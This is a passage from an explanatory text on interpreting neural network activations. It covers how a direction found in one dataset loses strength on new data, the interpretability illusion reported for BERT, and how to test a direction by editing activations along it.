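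Real patterns usually look weaker in a picture of new data. Suppose 30 of 300 inputs share a property, their activations have 4,096 numbers with noise of standard deviation 1, and the analyst chooses the direction between the two group averages. If Δ is the true distance between the groups' centres and s is the length of the noise in the difference between the averages (here 12.3), the gap is about √(Δ² + s²) in the original picture and about Δ² / √(Δ² + s²) in the new one.

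| True distance between the centres | Gap in the original picture | Gap in new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 13.7 | 2.6 |

The two cases look almost the same in the original pictures and can be distinguished only with the new data. The difference is real, even though it shrinks from 13.7 to 2.6. The chosen direction is mostly noise, so it captures less than half of the true distance of 6. The analyst could use more inputs to find a better direction and then test it on a third set.

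### The BERT illusion

New inputs from the same source share that source's peculiarities, so a pattern may hold for them but not for inputs from elsewhere. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A common way to interpret one of its neurons was to collect the sentences that activated it most strongly and look for a shared theme. The researchers did this with four collections of text, including Wikipedia and a set of books. A neuron often seemed to represent a single, simple concept in one collection and something else in another. The same was true of directions that combine many neurons.

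"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to the narrowness of each collection of sentences and partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Suppose activations move along the same direction when a sentence is about music and when it is about war. The ten sentences furthest along this direction would all be about music in a collection of concert reviews, and all about war in a collection of military histories. Someone who looked only at the concert reviews could conclude that the direction represents music alone. Splitting the reviews into two halves wouldn't reveal the error, because the top sentences in both halves would be about music.

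The same problem can occur in models newer than BERT. An analyst who finds a cluster of legal texts in a tour of web pages could apply the frozen frame to court transcripts, contracts and news reports about trials. If only the legal web pages separate from other texts, the direction may represent a layout or a standard phrase they share. A pattern that doesn't carry over may still be real within the first collection, but the analyst then needs to describe it more narrowly.

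### Changing the activation

All the checks so far concern how activations are arranged. To find out whether the network uses a pattern, the analyst changes an activation x along the direction u they found, lets the remaining layers run and measures the output. If u has length 1, the formula

x′ = x + (c − x·u)u

moves the activation to position c along u and leaves its position in every perpendicular direction unchanged. In the example of the two slices of bread, u is (0.71, 0.71, 0), and the right-hand corner of slice A is at (3, −1, 3), with a position of 1.41. Setting c to −1.41 gives (1, −3, 3), which is exactly the right-hand corner of slice B. If the network uses the gap between the slices, its output should now resemble its output for B. The interventions on the weekday circle work in a similar way, with two directions instead of one.

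Before moving the activations along u, the analyst should predict how the output will change. The actual change should then be compared with the effect of equally long moves in other directions, because a big enough push in any direction will disturb a network. The comparison is fairer if the activations vary about as much along those directions as along u, since a move of three units may be ordinary in one direction and far outside the normal range in another.

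A successful edit still doesn't prove that u is the direction the network uses. If the network uses a direction v that has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with u, moving an activation by 10 units along u also moves it by 3 units along v, which may be enough to change the output. This may be partly why Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders did as well as trained ones at editing. To check for this, the analyst can split u into a part along a suspected v and a part perpendicular to it, and test each separately. If only the part along v changes the output, the pattern in the original view came from u's overlap with v.
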